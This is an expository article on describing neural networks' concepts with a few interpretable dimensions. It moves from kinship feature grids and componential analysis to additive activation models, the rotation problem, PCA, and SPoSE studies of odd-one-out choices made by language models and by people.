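# Decomposing a neural network's concepts into a few interpretable dimensions

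## What a feature grid is, shown on family terms

A feature grid is a table that describes a family of related concepts by a few properties. Each concept has a row and each property has a column, and whoever makes the table expects those few properties to capture most of the differences between the concepts. Anthropologists made such tables for kinship words in the 1950s. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now similarly claim that language and vision models represent a family of concepts, such as emotions or cities, with a few dimensions that do not overlap.

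A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, using numerical settings adjusted during training. For each input, such as a word, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, often with a thousand or more entries. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so an activation with a thousand entries is a point in a space with a thousand axes, and the step from one point to another has a length and a direction. Here, "dimension" usually means a property on which the concepts in a family differ, such as sex among relatives, rather than one of those axes. A concept's value on a dimension is called its loading.

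### The kinship grid

Eight English family terms form a complete grid with three columns. "Direct" relatives are ancestors and descendants, while "collateral" relatives are connected through someone's brother or sister.

| Word | Sex | Generation | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | male | older | direct |
| mother | female | older | direct |
| son | male | younger | direct |
| daughter | female | younger | direct |
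| uncle | male | older | collateral |
| aunt | female | older | collateral |
| nephew | male | younger | collateral |
| niece | female | younger | collateral |

Two values in each of three columns give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and each combination has exactly one word.

The method behind the table is componential analysis. Goodenough, in the encyclopedia article *Componential Analysis*, traces the name to linguistics, where it referred to the criteria that separate one category of speech sound from another. He had tried the method on the kinship terms of Truk, an island group in the Pacific, in 1951, and in 1956 he and Floyd Lounsbury independently published full accounts of it. The analyst lists all the relatives that a word can refer to, such as mother's brother, father's brother and father's sister's husband for *uncle*, and looks for a set of conditions that picks out exactly that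 list. Goodenough's conditions for *uncle* are that the person is male, is two steps of kinship away, is outside the direct line, belongs to a senior generation, and has no link by marriage except in that senior generation. The analyst can check these conditions by changing one at a time, which should give a different English word. Changing the sex to female gives *aunt*, increasing the distance gives *great-uncle*, moving the person into the direct line gives *grandfather*, and moving him to a junior generation gives *nephew*.

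Goodenough needs five conditions where the small table has three columns. One of the extra conditions, distance from the speaker, splits the eight words in the same way as the third column, because everyone in the direct line is one step away and everyone in the collateral line is two. The third column could therefore just as well be headed "distance". Adding *grandfather* separates the two labels, since a grandfather is in the direct line but two steps away. A column only splits the words into groups, and its heading is an interpretation that more words can overturn.

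A grid also predicts which relatives should seem alike. The usual test is the odd-one-out task, which consists of picking the least similar of three items. Anthropologists called it the triad test, and machine-learning researchers often call it the triplet task. Among father, son and aunt, for example, father and son share two features (sex and line), father and aunt share one (generation), and son and aunt share none, so aunt should be the odd one out.

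Counting shared features doesn't always identify the odd one out. With father, mother and son, father shares two features with each of the others, so either mother or son could be the odd one out. The eight words make 56 triads, and only 24 of them have a single closest pair. In another 24, two pairs tie for closest, and in the last 8, all three pairs tie. To predict people's choices in the tied triads, the grid needs weights, such as counting sex more than generation.

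*Cousin* does not fit the table. An English cousin may be male or female, so the sex column has no value, and cousins typically belong to the speaker's own generation, so neither "older" nor "younger" applies. Writing "either" in the sex column would leave it unclear whether to count *cousin* and *uncle* as sharing a sex. Goodenough called a set of words a "paradigm" if every variable applies to every word, and a "taxonomy" if some variables apply only within one branch. The kinship systems that anthropologists had analysed by then were mixtures of the two. His worked example is the twelve kinship terms of Moala, an island in Fiji. He needs five variables for them, and only one, the number of generations between the two people, applies to all twelve terms.

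How well a plain grid works depends on the language. *Logical word learning* simulates a learner acquiring different kinship systems. At one extreme, generation and gender fully describe the six kin terms of Pukapukan, a Polynesian language. The nine English terms in the same simulations also require parent-child relations. The French words *cousin* and *cousine* specify sex, which the English *cousin* does not, but they still leave generation unspecified.

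### Does a correct grid show how anyone thinks?

In a short 1964 paper subtitled "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus?", the anthropologist Robbins Burling doubted that a grid that puts every relative under the right word shows anything about the minds of the people who use the words. Horsten divides this criticism into two points in *Kinship Terminology As A Deictic System*, a doctoral thesis that surveys a century of kinship research.

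The first problem is that far too many grids work. Eight words fit into eight cells in 40,320 ways, and 840 different grids remain even if we ignore the order of the columns and of the values within them. One of these grids keeps generation and line but replaces sex with a column that puts father, daughter, uncle and niece in one group and mother, son, aunt and nephew in the other. This property is strange because it groups older males with younger females, but the eight words still sit in eight separate cells, so someone who reckoned kinship this way would never call a relative by the wrong name.

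Dell Hymes, a linguistic anthropologist, replied that the solutions aren't all equally likely, since an analyst begins with the questions that speakers themselves ask about their relatives. Burling accepted this. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ruling out a column just because it looks strange. For example, one of Goodenough's five Moala variables is whether the number of certain sex differences and marriages along the chain of relatives between two people is odd or even. He adds that nobody has to count, because two people can work out whether their tie is odd or even from each one's tie to a relative they share.

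The exchange did not refute Burling's second point, that a set of rules may predict which word people use without being how they arrive at it. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins had already distinguished in 1960 between "structural" reality (the definition predicts usage) and "psychological" reality (the definition matches how users reckon). They thought researchers could approximate psychological reality with enough testing. Burling thought this goal was an illusion and denied that one can infer cognition from behaviour at all.

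A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade tested it, also in 1964. They predicted that the more components two kinship words share, the more similarly people will respond to them. This test can work because two grids that name relatives equally well can imply different similarities. With the strange column above, any two of father, son and aunt share exactly one feature, so none is the odd one out, whereas in the ordinary grid aunt is.

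The real experiment compared Romney and D'Andrade's own grid with one by Wallace and Atkins. The main new feature of Romney and D'Andrade's grid was a component for reciprocity, which treats grandfather and grandson, for example, as two ends of one relation. They gave people groups of three terms drawn from eight male kinship terms. According to Horsten, the pairs that people most often kept together all differed in a single component of Romney and D'Andrade's grid, whereas some of them differed in more than one component of Wallace and Atkins's. The pattern was less clear for pairs that people kept together less often. A second method, in which people rated each term on scales, left too many unexplained discrepancies to be conclusive.

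So the triad results supported one grid over another, which correct naming could not do, though how much more they show is debatable. P. J. Pelto objected in 1966 that an all-male list leaves out sex, an obvious dimension of the system, and he suspected that Americans might have several kinship systems, depending on age or sex. Nerlove and Burton (1972) applied other techniques to the same data and found support for all four of Romney and D'Andrade's dimensions, and for the assumption that the result would carry over to a list with female terms. Fillenbaum and Rapoport (1971) also found a good fit. Horsten worries that feelings influence the choices. The college-age participants tended to undervalue relationships they had not yet experienced, and kinship components don't explain that.

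Later work by Romney and his colleagues relied less on lists of components and more on maps. In *Culture as shared cognitive representations*, Romney, Boyd and colleagues (1996) define the meaning structure of English kinship terms as an arrangement in a space, where terms that people judge more similar lie closer together, and they investigate how far English speakers share it. The map depends on which words are included, so a list of only blood relatives could not show how they differ from step-relatives. In *Cognitive aspects of step-terms in American kinship*, Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999) included words like *stepfather* in the judgements they collected from college students and found that this distinction was crucial.

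### From columns to directions

Burling was pessimistic because researchers can only watch people from the outside. With a network, they can record the activation for *uncle*, compare it with the one for *aunt*, and even alter it. This allows a more exact version of the grid, though it doesn't solve the problem.

Write +1 for male, older and direct, and −1 for female, younger and collateral. The additive model says that the activation for a word *w* is

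$$x_w = m + s_w\,a + g_w\,b + l_w\,d + r_w$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the eight activations, $s_w$, $g_w$ and $l_w$ are the word's three values from the table, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are three directions in activation space, one for each column. The last term, $r_w$, is the remainder. Each direction is easy to estimate. For sex, we subtract the average activation of the four female words from that of the four male words and halve the result.

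The test is to subtract words that differ in one column only:

$$x_{\text{uncle}} - x_{\text{aunt}} = 2a + (r_{\text{uncle}} - r_{\text{aunt}})$$

$$x_{\text{father}} - x_{\text{mother}} = 2a + (r_{\text{father}} - r_{\text{mother}})$$

If the remainders are small, the two differences are nearly the same, and so are son minus daughter and nephew minus niece. But the remainders could easily turn out to be large. Eight arbitrary points take eight vectors to describe, and the additive model uses only four ($m$, $a$, $b$ and $d$). The other four have to go into the remainders. If being female meant something different for an aunt than for a mother, that difference would show up there. Geometrically, eight points can spread out over seven directions around their mean, and the grid confines them to a flat region with three, called a subspace.

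The counting rule for triads is a special case. If $a$, $b$ and $d$ have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, and there is no remainder, then the squared distance between two words is $4|a|^2$ times the number of columns in which they differ. If the three lengths are allowed to vary, the same equation also gives the weights that break ties.

In *Le sens de la famille* (2024), Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues applied a loose version of this treatment to word embeddings for 25 French kinship nouns. Word embeddings, which predate today's language models, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. The team trained theirs with word2vec, a method from 2013, on five collections of text: novels, web pages, *Le Monde*, academic articles and Wikipedia. They coded each noun for gender, steps up the family tree, steps down it, a sibling link and a marriage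 link. An *oncle* may be a parent's brother or the husband of a parent's sister, so its marriage value is 0.5. French also marks gender on articles and adjectives, and this grammar alone could have produced a gender dimension, so they removed those marks from the text before training. They also replaced all proper names with a placeholder.

For each of the 300 pairs of nouns, they then compared the differences on the five features with the cosine between the two embeddings, a measure of similarity that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All five features had an effect in the expected direction in all five collections. Together they explained about 38% of the variation in similarity for *Le Monde*, 36% for Wikipedia and 24% for the novels, but only 11% for the web pages. The feature whose removal lowered this share most varied by collection. It was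 gender for Wikipedia, where the share halved, but steps up the tree for the novels and marriage for *Le Monde* and the web pages.

That is evidence for a partial grid, which leaves well over half the variation unexplained. Unlike Romney and D'Andrade, Tanguy and colleagues did not test a rival set of features, so a different five might do as well or better. The 300 pairs are also not independent, because they are made from only 25 words, so the reported significance levels overstate the evidence.

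A newer study, *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026), fits an additive model to activations from the part of Meta's NLLB-200 translation model that processes the source text, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The columns here are concept and language, and each activation is the sum of a mean, a vector for the concept, a vector for the language and a remainder. For single words with no context, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%. When the words were placed in a fixed English sentence, the language share fell to 3.8% and the concept share rose to 64.4%. The additive model accounts for most of the variance in both conditions, but leaves nearly a third unexplained in each.

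Mathewson also tested whether the difference between two words, such as woman minus man, points the same way in every language. The test used 15 pairs related by opposition, gender or kinship and 7 unrelated pairs, such as tree and red. The differences pointed in similar directions across languages, with an average cosine of 0.84 between each language's difference and the average difference for that pair. But the unrelated pairs scored 0.86 and the related ones 0.82, so the score doesn't measure a meaningful relation between the words.

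The explanation is geometric. Say two concepts lie a distance $D$ apart on average, and the quirks of individual languages add scatter of size $\sigma$ to their difference. Then the expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $D$ three times $\sigma$, this already gives about 0.95 whether or not the two concepts are related, so far-apart concepts score high automatically. Once Mathewson allowed for distance, related pairs scored an average of 0.012 above the trend and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it, with man–woman among the highest. The effect is small but statistically clear. The remainders provide more convincing evidence. In languages where *man* is displaced from its usual position, *woman* tends to be displaced in a similar direction (a cosine of 0.35, the highest of any pair), while for unrelated pairs the cosine is around zero.

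All of this evidence comes from following one pair at a time across languages. It supports a stable difference between man and woman. A kinship grid also requires that difference to be the same vector as father minus mother and uncle minus aunt, which this evidence doesn't show. The distance problem will affect any test of this too, so a high cosine between two differences won't be enough without control pairs at matched distances.

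### What "non-overlapping" can mean

People who propose a feature grid for a network nearly always say that its dimensions don't overlap, are independent, or are orthogonal. These terms refer to at least three different properties, and a grid can have one without the others.

Two directions $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so that their dot product $a \cdot b$ is zero. Correlation instead concerns the values in the table. Two columns are uncorrelated if knowing a concept's value in one doesn't help in guessing its value in the other. In the complete kinship grid, all three columns are uncorrelated because every combination occurs once. Dropping aunt and niece from the list changes the correlation between sex and line to −0.5, since both remaining collateral relatives are men, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

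In the remaining sense, which concerns behaviour, non-overlap means that changing the sex dimension inside the model should not change its answers to questions about generation and line. Having $a$ and $d$ at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because a later layer may read line along a direction that isn't at right angles to $a$, in which case a push along $a$ changes the answer. Answers about line can also hold steady when $a$ and $d$ are not at right angles, if later layers read line along a direction that is at right angles to $a$. A claim of non-overlap therefore means little unless we know whether it refers to directions, values or answers.

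### The rotation problem

Often nobody has a table to start from, and researchers try to discover the dimensions from similarities alone. Here they face a difficulty that more data of the same kind cannot cure. Put the loadings in a matrix $Y$, with a row for each concept and a column for each dimension, and measure the similarity of two concepts by multiplying their loadings dimension by dimension and adding up. Let $R$ be any rotation of the axes, so that $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Then

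$$S = YY^{\top}$$

$$(YR)(YR)^{\top} = YRR^{\top}Y^{\top} = YY^{\top} = S$$

The turned dimensions give exactly the same similarities. This is the rotation problem.

On the axes of sex and generation, four of the family words have these positions: father is at (1, 1), mother at (−1, 1), son at (1, −1) and daughter at (−1, −1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, father and daughter sit at opposite ends of one axis, and mother and son at opposite ends of the other. Each pair is at zero on the other pair's axis. The similarities between the words haven't changed, but neither axis now corresponds to sex or generation.

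Choosing between sets of axes that fit equally well requires a criterion other than fit. For example, when researchers fit dimensions to odd-one-out choices, they may forbid negative loadings and favour loadings of zero. Such rules can help a great deal, but they are assumptions about what real dimensions look like. In the four-word example, the turned axes contain more zeros than sex and generation do, so a simple preference for zeros would pick the wrong pair.

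Principal component analysis (PCA), probably the most common tool for this job, chooses between equally good sets of axes by how much the activations vary along each axis. It finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The method forces the axes to be at right angles and the concepts' values along them to be uncorrelated, so a paper that finds orthogonal dimensions with PCA hasn't shown that the network's own dimensions are orthogonal. If the network's real directions aren't at right angles to each other, PCA can't return all of them. And if several real directions carry equal variation, as in the idealised kinship grid, PCA can't distinguish them from a rotated version.

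A PCA axis can still match something outside the analysis, and such a match is a finding. Mathewson ran PCA on eleven colour words in the same translation model. According to Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study, languages acquire basic colour words in an order that runs from black and white to purple, pink and orange. The first axis lined up with that order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten of the words. But it accounted for only 22.8% of the variation, so most of the differences between the colour words lie on other axes.

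### Three tests of a grid

The weakest evidence for a grid is fit, which is how much of the variation in activations or similarities its dimensions account for. The French kinship figures are measures of fit. Adding any dimension improves fit, and seven dimensions are enough to fit any eight words perfectly. Rotating the dimensions also leaves fit unchanged.

In a stricter, held-out test, the researcher fits the dimensions on some judgements or concepts and then predicts others. Romney and D'Andrade's triads came close to this, because their grid came from an analysis of what the words refer to, not from the similarity choices it had to predict. For a network, the grid should be tested on the model's own similarity judgements, ratings or answers, since a grid that predicts people's choices may still describe the model badly. It also helps to know the reliability ceiling, which is the best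 score any account could reach given how consistently the judge repeats its own answers. If a model gives a different answer a quarter of the time when someone asks it the same thing again, the grid's errors may be due entirely to that inconsistency.

Burling's objection applies even to perfect held-out prediction, because rules can predict answers without producing them. An intervention can address this objection by changing part of an activation and observing how the output changes. Under the additive model, subtracting $2a$ from the activation for *uncle* gives the activation for *aunt*, apart from the remainders. If the model then continues as it would after *aunt*, writing "she" where it would have written "he", and still treats the person as older and outside the direct line, then the sex direction helps produce the output without affecting the other two answers. Intervention can also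 distinguish between axes that fit the data equally well. Moving an activation along the turned axis from father to daughter changes both sex and generation, whereas moving it along $a$ should change only sex.

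## Everyday objects in the odd-one-out choices of language models

The kinship grid started from definitions, but dogs, hammers and tomatoes have no comparable set of columns because they differ in material, use, shape, colour and much else. Researchers have therefore collected millions of odd-one-out choices and searched for the dimensions that best explain them. They first did this with people and have more recently given the same task to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text.

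Most of this work uses sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with 1,854 objects. Online workers saw unlabelled photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. People may put a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

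### How SPoSE turns choices into dimensions

SPoSE gives each object a loading on every dimension, and no loading can be negative. A loading of zero means that the property plays no part in how people judge the object. If $x_{if}$ is the loading of object $i$ on dimension $f$, the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their loadings:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A dimension therefore adds to the similarity of two objects only if both load on it. Picking $k$ as the odd one out is the same as keeping $i$ and $j$ together, and the model gives that choice the probability

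$$p(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This formula is a softmax. It turns the three similarities into probabilities that add up to one, and the most similar pair gets the highest probability.

A toy version has two dimensions, animal and tool. Dog has the loadings (2, 0), cow (1.5, 0) and hammer (0, 2). The dot product of dog and cow is 3, and the dot product of either animal with hammer is 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the hammer is the odd one out with a probability of 20.1/22.1, or about 0.91. Larger loadings represent a more decisive judge. Halving all of them lowers the similarity of dog and cow to 0.75 and the hammer's probability to 0.51.

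To find the loadings, a computer starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{\text{choices}} \log p \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if}$$

The first part is large when the loadings give low probabilities to the choices people made. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total of the loadings and so pushes them towards zero unless they help to explain choices. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values for it and kept the one that best predicted choices they had left out of the fitting. *VICE* (2022), a paper on a related method, restates the two rules as an assumption, made before seeing any data, that loadings follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.

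The penalty also determines how many dimensions remain. Suppose two dimensions have identical loadings, and two objects each have a loading of 1 on both. Together the dimensions contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity, and the penalty applies to a total loading of 2 for each object. A single dimension with a loading of $\sqrt{2}$ for both objects makes the same contribution, but the penalty then applies to a loading of only 1.41 for each. SPoSE therefore merges dimensions that are nearly the same, and the loadings on the redundant one shrink towards zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and ended up with 49. A typical object had non-zero loadings on 14 of them.

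The model predicted people's choices well. It agreed with 63.7% of the answers on 614 new triplets, each judged by at least 20 people. People often disagreed, so the reliability ceiling was 67.3%. In a harder test, the team removed every triplet containing two or more of 48 chosen objects and refitted the model. Its predicted similarities among those 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with the similarities implied by people's choices.

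### How far the two rules settle the axes

SPoSE's probabilities depend only on dot products, which stay the same when the axes are rotated, so fit alone can't determine the axes, but requiring loadings to be non-negative can. In the toy example, dog and cow lie on one edge of the permitted quadrant and hammer lies on the other. Any small rotation of the axes would give either the two animals or the hammer a negative loading, so the only possible axes are animal and tool, in either order.

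This works because some objects have one property and none of the other. Suppose instead that there are two objects, at (2, 1) and (1, 2). The axes can then turn by up to about 27 degrees in either direction without making any loading negative, so the sparsity penalty determines their position. The original loadings add up to 6. Turning the axes until the first object lies on one of them reduces the total to about 5.4, so SPoSE would end up with the turned axes even if the original ones were the real properties behind the choices.

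The rules don't fully determine the dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit 11 times from different random starts, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of these had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension from another run, so most dimensions are stable, but around ten per run are not.

SPoSE can't put opposites at two ends of a scale, because its values can't go below zero. A kinship grid needs only one column for sex, with male at one end and female at the other, but the dimensions that SPoSE later produced from a larger set of human choices include separate "feminine" and "masculine" ones. A model that allowed opposite ends might need fewer columns.

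The columns can also correlate. In the toy example, no object loads on both animal and tool, yet their loadings correlate at −0.97, since being one rules out being the other. SPoSE also allows a "dessert" column to correlate positively with a "food" column, whereas PCA would force such columns to be uncorrelated. This makes SPoSE's dimensions easier to name, but they don't satisfy non-overlap of values. Choices alone also can't show whether the dimensions correspond to directions at right angles inside a network.

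### Two language models make 4.7 million choices each

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied SPoSE to two commercial systems in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They used the same 1,854 objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets, and gave each model the roughly 4.7 million triplets (0.44%) that people had judged in an earlier project.

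OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short description from WordNet (a lexical database), Google or Wikipedia. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received three photographs side by side. The team asked both models to answer first and then explain. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.01, close to the minimum. To measure reliability, they also asked each model about 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times each.

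| Judge | Accuracy on held-out choices | Reliability ceiling | Accuracy as a share of the ceiling | Same share, measured from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% | 91% |

Each row shows how well the dimensions derived from one judge's choices predict that same judge's choices. The first three columns of figures come from Du and colleagues. Guessing gets a third of the triplets right, so the last column is calculated after subtracting 33.3 points from both accuracy and ceiling. This correction makes the fit to the models look much weaker than the fit to people.

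The human and model ceilings also measure different things. The human data pool the answers of 12,340 people, and much of the inconsistency is disagreement between them. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), who collected these answers, repeated some triplets for the same person and found a ceiling of about 86% within a person, compared with about 68% between people. They call 86% an upper bound because the repeats came soon after the originals and people may have remembered their answers. The human dimensions therefore describe an average person. The rows for the two models each describe a single judge, which should be easier, but the loadings still fall 8 to 10 percentage points short of the ceiling set by that judge's consistency. Either the loadings are imprecise, or the models sometimes choose in ways that a dot product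 can't express.

A ceiling of 65.1% is also surprisingly low, because the model should give nearly the same answer every time at that temperature. If the order of the objects varied between repeats, a bias towards the first or last object would lower the ceiling. No set of loadings could capture that bias, because a dot product does not depend on the objects' order.

Du and colleagues had the models pick the odd one out in every possible triplet of 48 objects, then calculated how often each pair stayed together. The similarities predicted from the dimensions correlated with these frequencies at 0.71 for ChatGPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. Each object relies mainly on a few of the 66 dimensions. To retain 95 to 99% of the full predictive performance, it was enough to keep each object's 3 to 8 strongest dimensions for ChatGPT-3.5, 2 to 10 for Gemini and 7 to 13 for people.

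### Naming the columns

SPoSE doesn't name the dimensions it finds. For each dimension, Du and colleagues made a strip of 12 pictures from the objects with the highest loadings. Ten of the paper's authors described each strip in one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a label. The labels for ChatGPT-3.5 include "wild animal-related", "weapon-related" and "hot drink-related". The team judged that a single label clearly explained 60 of the 66 dimensions for ChatGPT-3.5, 57 for Gemini and 62 for people. When they ran SPoSE on random representations, the dimensions made no sense, so the method doesn't produce interpretable dimensions from every input.

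The labels are less certain. They come from people who knew what the study was about, and they describe only the objects at the top of each list. Other objects might suggest a different label, as with the kinship column that could mean either "line" or "distance". A later Gemini model, which named each dimension from nine pictures, often agreed with Du and colleagues but sometimes gave a very different label. It called one ChatGPT-3.5 dimension "modes of transportation" where they had written "modern life-related", and one Gemini dimension "different watercrafts/vessels" where they had written "grand/spectacular". They attribute these differences to the model's limited ability to generalise across pictures. That may be right, but in some cases the pictures may fit more than one description.

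Zheng and colleagues had tested the meaning of their human dimensions more strictly. They took an existing list of 5,929 properties that people had named for objects, such as "is red" or "made of metal", and used it to predict each dimension's loadings for held-out objects. The median correlation between predicted and actual loadings was 0.58, so the named properties account for roughly a third of the variation in a typical dimension.

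### Where the models differ from people

Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions shared by humans and both models, but they lower the threshold to 0.2 for this count, and two dimensions with a correlation of 0.2 share only 4% of their variance.

Animals, food, technology and transport appear in all three sets. The human set also has columns for white, red and black and for several shapes, such as tubular and spherical, which the paper lists as missing from the models. The human set has a broad food column, while ChatGPT-3.5 has separate columns for vegetables, fruit, nuts and frozen treats. ChatGPT-3.5 also separates livestock from wild animals. In one of the paper's examples, people chose by "red" while ChatGPT-3.5 chose by "protective".

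The colours could be missing from ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions because of its input. People saw a photograph of one particular object, while the model read a general description of that kind of object, which may not mention colour. Du and colleagues found that the model's choices were closer to people's when it read descriptions of the actual images. This doesn't explain why Gemini, which saw photographs and acquired dimensions for roundness and graininess, has none for red or black.

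Some of the differences may also come only from how SPoSE divides concepts into dimensions. A human dimension for fluids corresponds to two Gemini dimensions, one for containers and one for fluids. Conversely, the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things merge into a Gemini dimension for insects. Two judges could make fairly similar choices overall and still get different dimensions, since small changes in the data can change whether SPoSE splits or merges them.

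The study also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of scenes. Gemini's dimensions predicted the brain responses nearly as well as the human ones did. Neither model had judged these scenes, so the team estimated each scene's loadings with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. Some of the match may therefore be due to CLIP.

### Why 66?

For people, the number 66 depends partly on how much data the researchers collected, which is a reason not to treat it as the number of properties that people or models use. The early dataset of 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions. By fitting subsets of it, Hebart and colleagues forecast that the number would level off at around 67.5 and would be about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million choices. They then expanded the dataset to 4.70 million choices and got 66.

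The 17 additional dimensions did not improve predictions overall. Accuracy on held-out choices was 64.60% with the smaller dataset and 64.13% with the larger one. Some of the new dimensions were splits of old ones. For example, a mixed dimension separated into "plant-related" and "green". The larger dataset mainly helped predict similarities within a category, such as between two animals, but these similarities rarely determine the choice in a random triplet.

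The sparsity penalty explains this growth. Plants and green things overlap so much that a single column covers most choices about them. Splitting that column adds to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only once enough choices depend on the difference between the two. The best penalty per unit of loading, $\lambda$, also fell. Zheng and colleagues used 0.008, whereas Du and colleagues give 0.00385 for the larger human dataset, although the two teams used different software.

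The number of dimensions depends on the method at least as much as on the amount of data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) condenses the same 4.7 million human choices into a table of pairwise similarities, then picks the number of dimensions by cross-validation, testing how well they predict similarities left out of the fit. It finds 35 dimensions, which predict 63.97% of held-out choices, compared with 64.12% for the 66 from SPoSE. That difference is too small to show whether people use 35 properties or 66.

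For the two language models, Du and colleagues chose the number of dimensions themselves. Predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions, and they kept the top 66 to match the human set. They also removed any dimension that correlated above 0.4 with one they had already kept, which partly explains why the remaining dimensions aren't strongly correlated.

### What newer studies add

Du and colleagues' results show what the method can find in a language model, but they are a poor guide to current models because ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 are several generations old. Cost limited their test of GPT-4 to 2,171 triplets, and its choices still differed noticeably from people's.

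Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested far more models on far fewer objects. They gave each of 77 open models about 35,000 questions covering 128 of the objects. For each question, the model chose which of two objects was more similar to a third. Models with instruction tuning, extra training to follow requests, matched human similarities better than models without it, while the number of parameters had little influence.

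The study doesn't show whether those models have the same dimensions as humans, though. The team set the number of dimensions to 30 in advance, because 30 captured over 95% of the variation in the human loadings. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to bring it as close as possible to the human one. A good match after this step means that the distances between objects are similar in the two maps, but the model's own axes could still be completely different.

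In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used the human dimensions to train models. They removed each of the 66 dimensions in turn to find which one most changed the predicted probability of a human choice. They then had a language model write a short rationale based on that dimension, such as both objects being metallic, and trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on the rationales and the choices. The trained models agreed with 56.2 to 57.0% of more than 450,000 human choices that they had not seen in training, well below the 64% that the loadings themselves achieve. A model can apparently justify a choice with a human dimension without weighing the dimensions as people do. These results also provide little evidence about which dimensions such models have before this training.

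### Do a model's choices reveal its activations?

SPoSE infers everything from a language model's answers, as psychologists have to do with people, which makes it useful for studying commercial models whose activations are not public. The resulting grid describes the model's behaviour, but there may be nothing inside the model that resembles it.

Du and colleagues checked this with two open models and only 48 objects. They compared the similarities implied by each model's choices with the cosine similarities of its activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the Qwen series. Qwen2-VL's activations came from the part that processes images, before the language part processed them, so a weaker match is unsurprising. In both models, the choices were closer to human similarities than the activations were, by 0.70 to 0.42 for Qwen2-VL but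 only 0.51 to 0.49 for Llama.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger comparison. It tested eight open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials. It used two tasks instead of the odd-one-out task. In forced choice, a model was given one noun and 16 candidates and had to select the two candidates most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, which compared it once with every other noun in the vocabulary. In free association, a model was given a noun and wrote any five words, 126 times per noun. Each task produced about 630 responses per noun.

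Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if they get similar responses. The team recorded each layer's activations for a noun in four settings: averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, in a question about the word's meaning, and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. They then correlated behavioural similarity with activation similarity across 500,000 pairs of nouns. Averaged over models, layers and settings, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

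The results behind those averages vary widely. Forced choice reached a mean of 0.55 for Google's Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions, but only 0.08 for Qwen2.5 when the team averaged its activations over ordinary sentences. Anyone describing how similar two words are inside a model therefore needs to specify the layer and context.

Free association did slightly worse than FastText (0.20), an older set of word vectors built without data from the model in question. This is probably because the free-association responses overlapped too little. Forced choice limits responses to the same 5,000 nouns, so any two nouns have many responses to compare. In free association, a model typically repeated about 22 different words for a noun, drawn from an open vocabulary, and two nouns often had few of them in common. The result therefore supports using tasks with fixed options, such as the odd-one-out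 task.

A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in activation similarity. The best predictor of a model's activations was the average of the other seven models' activations, with a correlation of 0.74. It is therefore unclear whether a model's choices reflect anything specific to that model or only what all such models have in common.

Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and used it to predict the activation similarity of pairs drawn from the remaining 20%. Older word vectors and the other models' activations together explained 56.9% of the variance for the unseen nouns. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The largest gain from behaviour was 15.9 points, for Gemma 2 with averaged sentences. These figures depend on first subtracting the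 average activation from every noun's activation. Without this step, the gain from forced choice dropped to 0.4 points.

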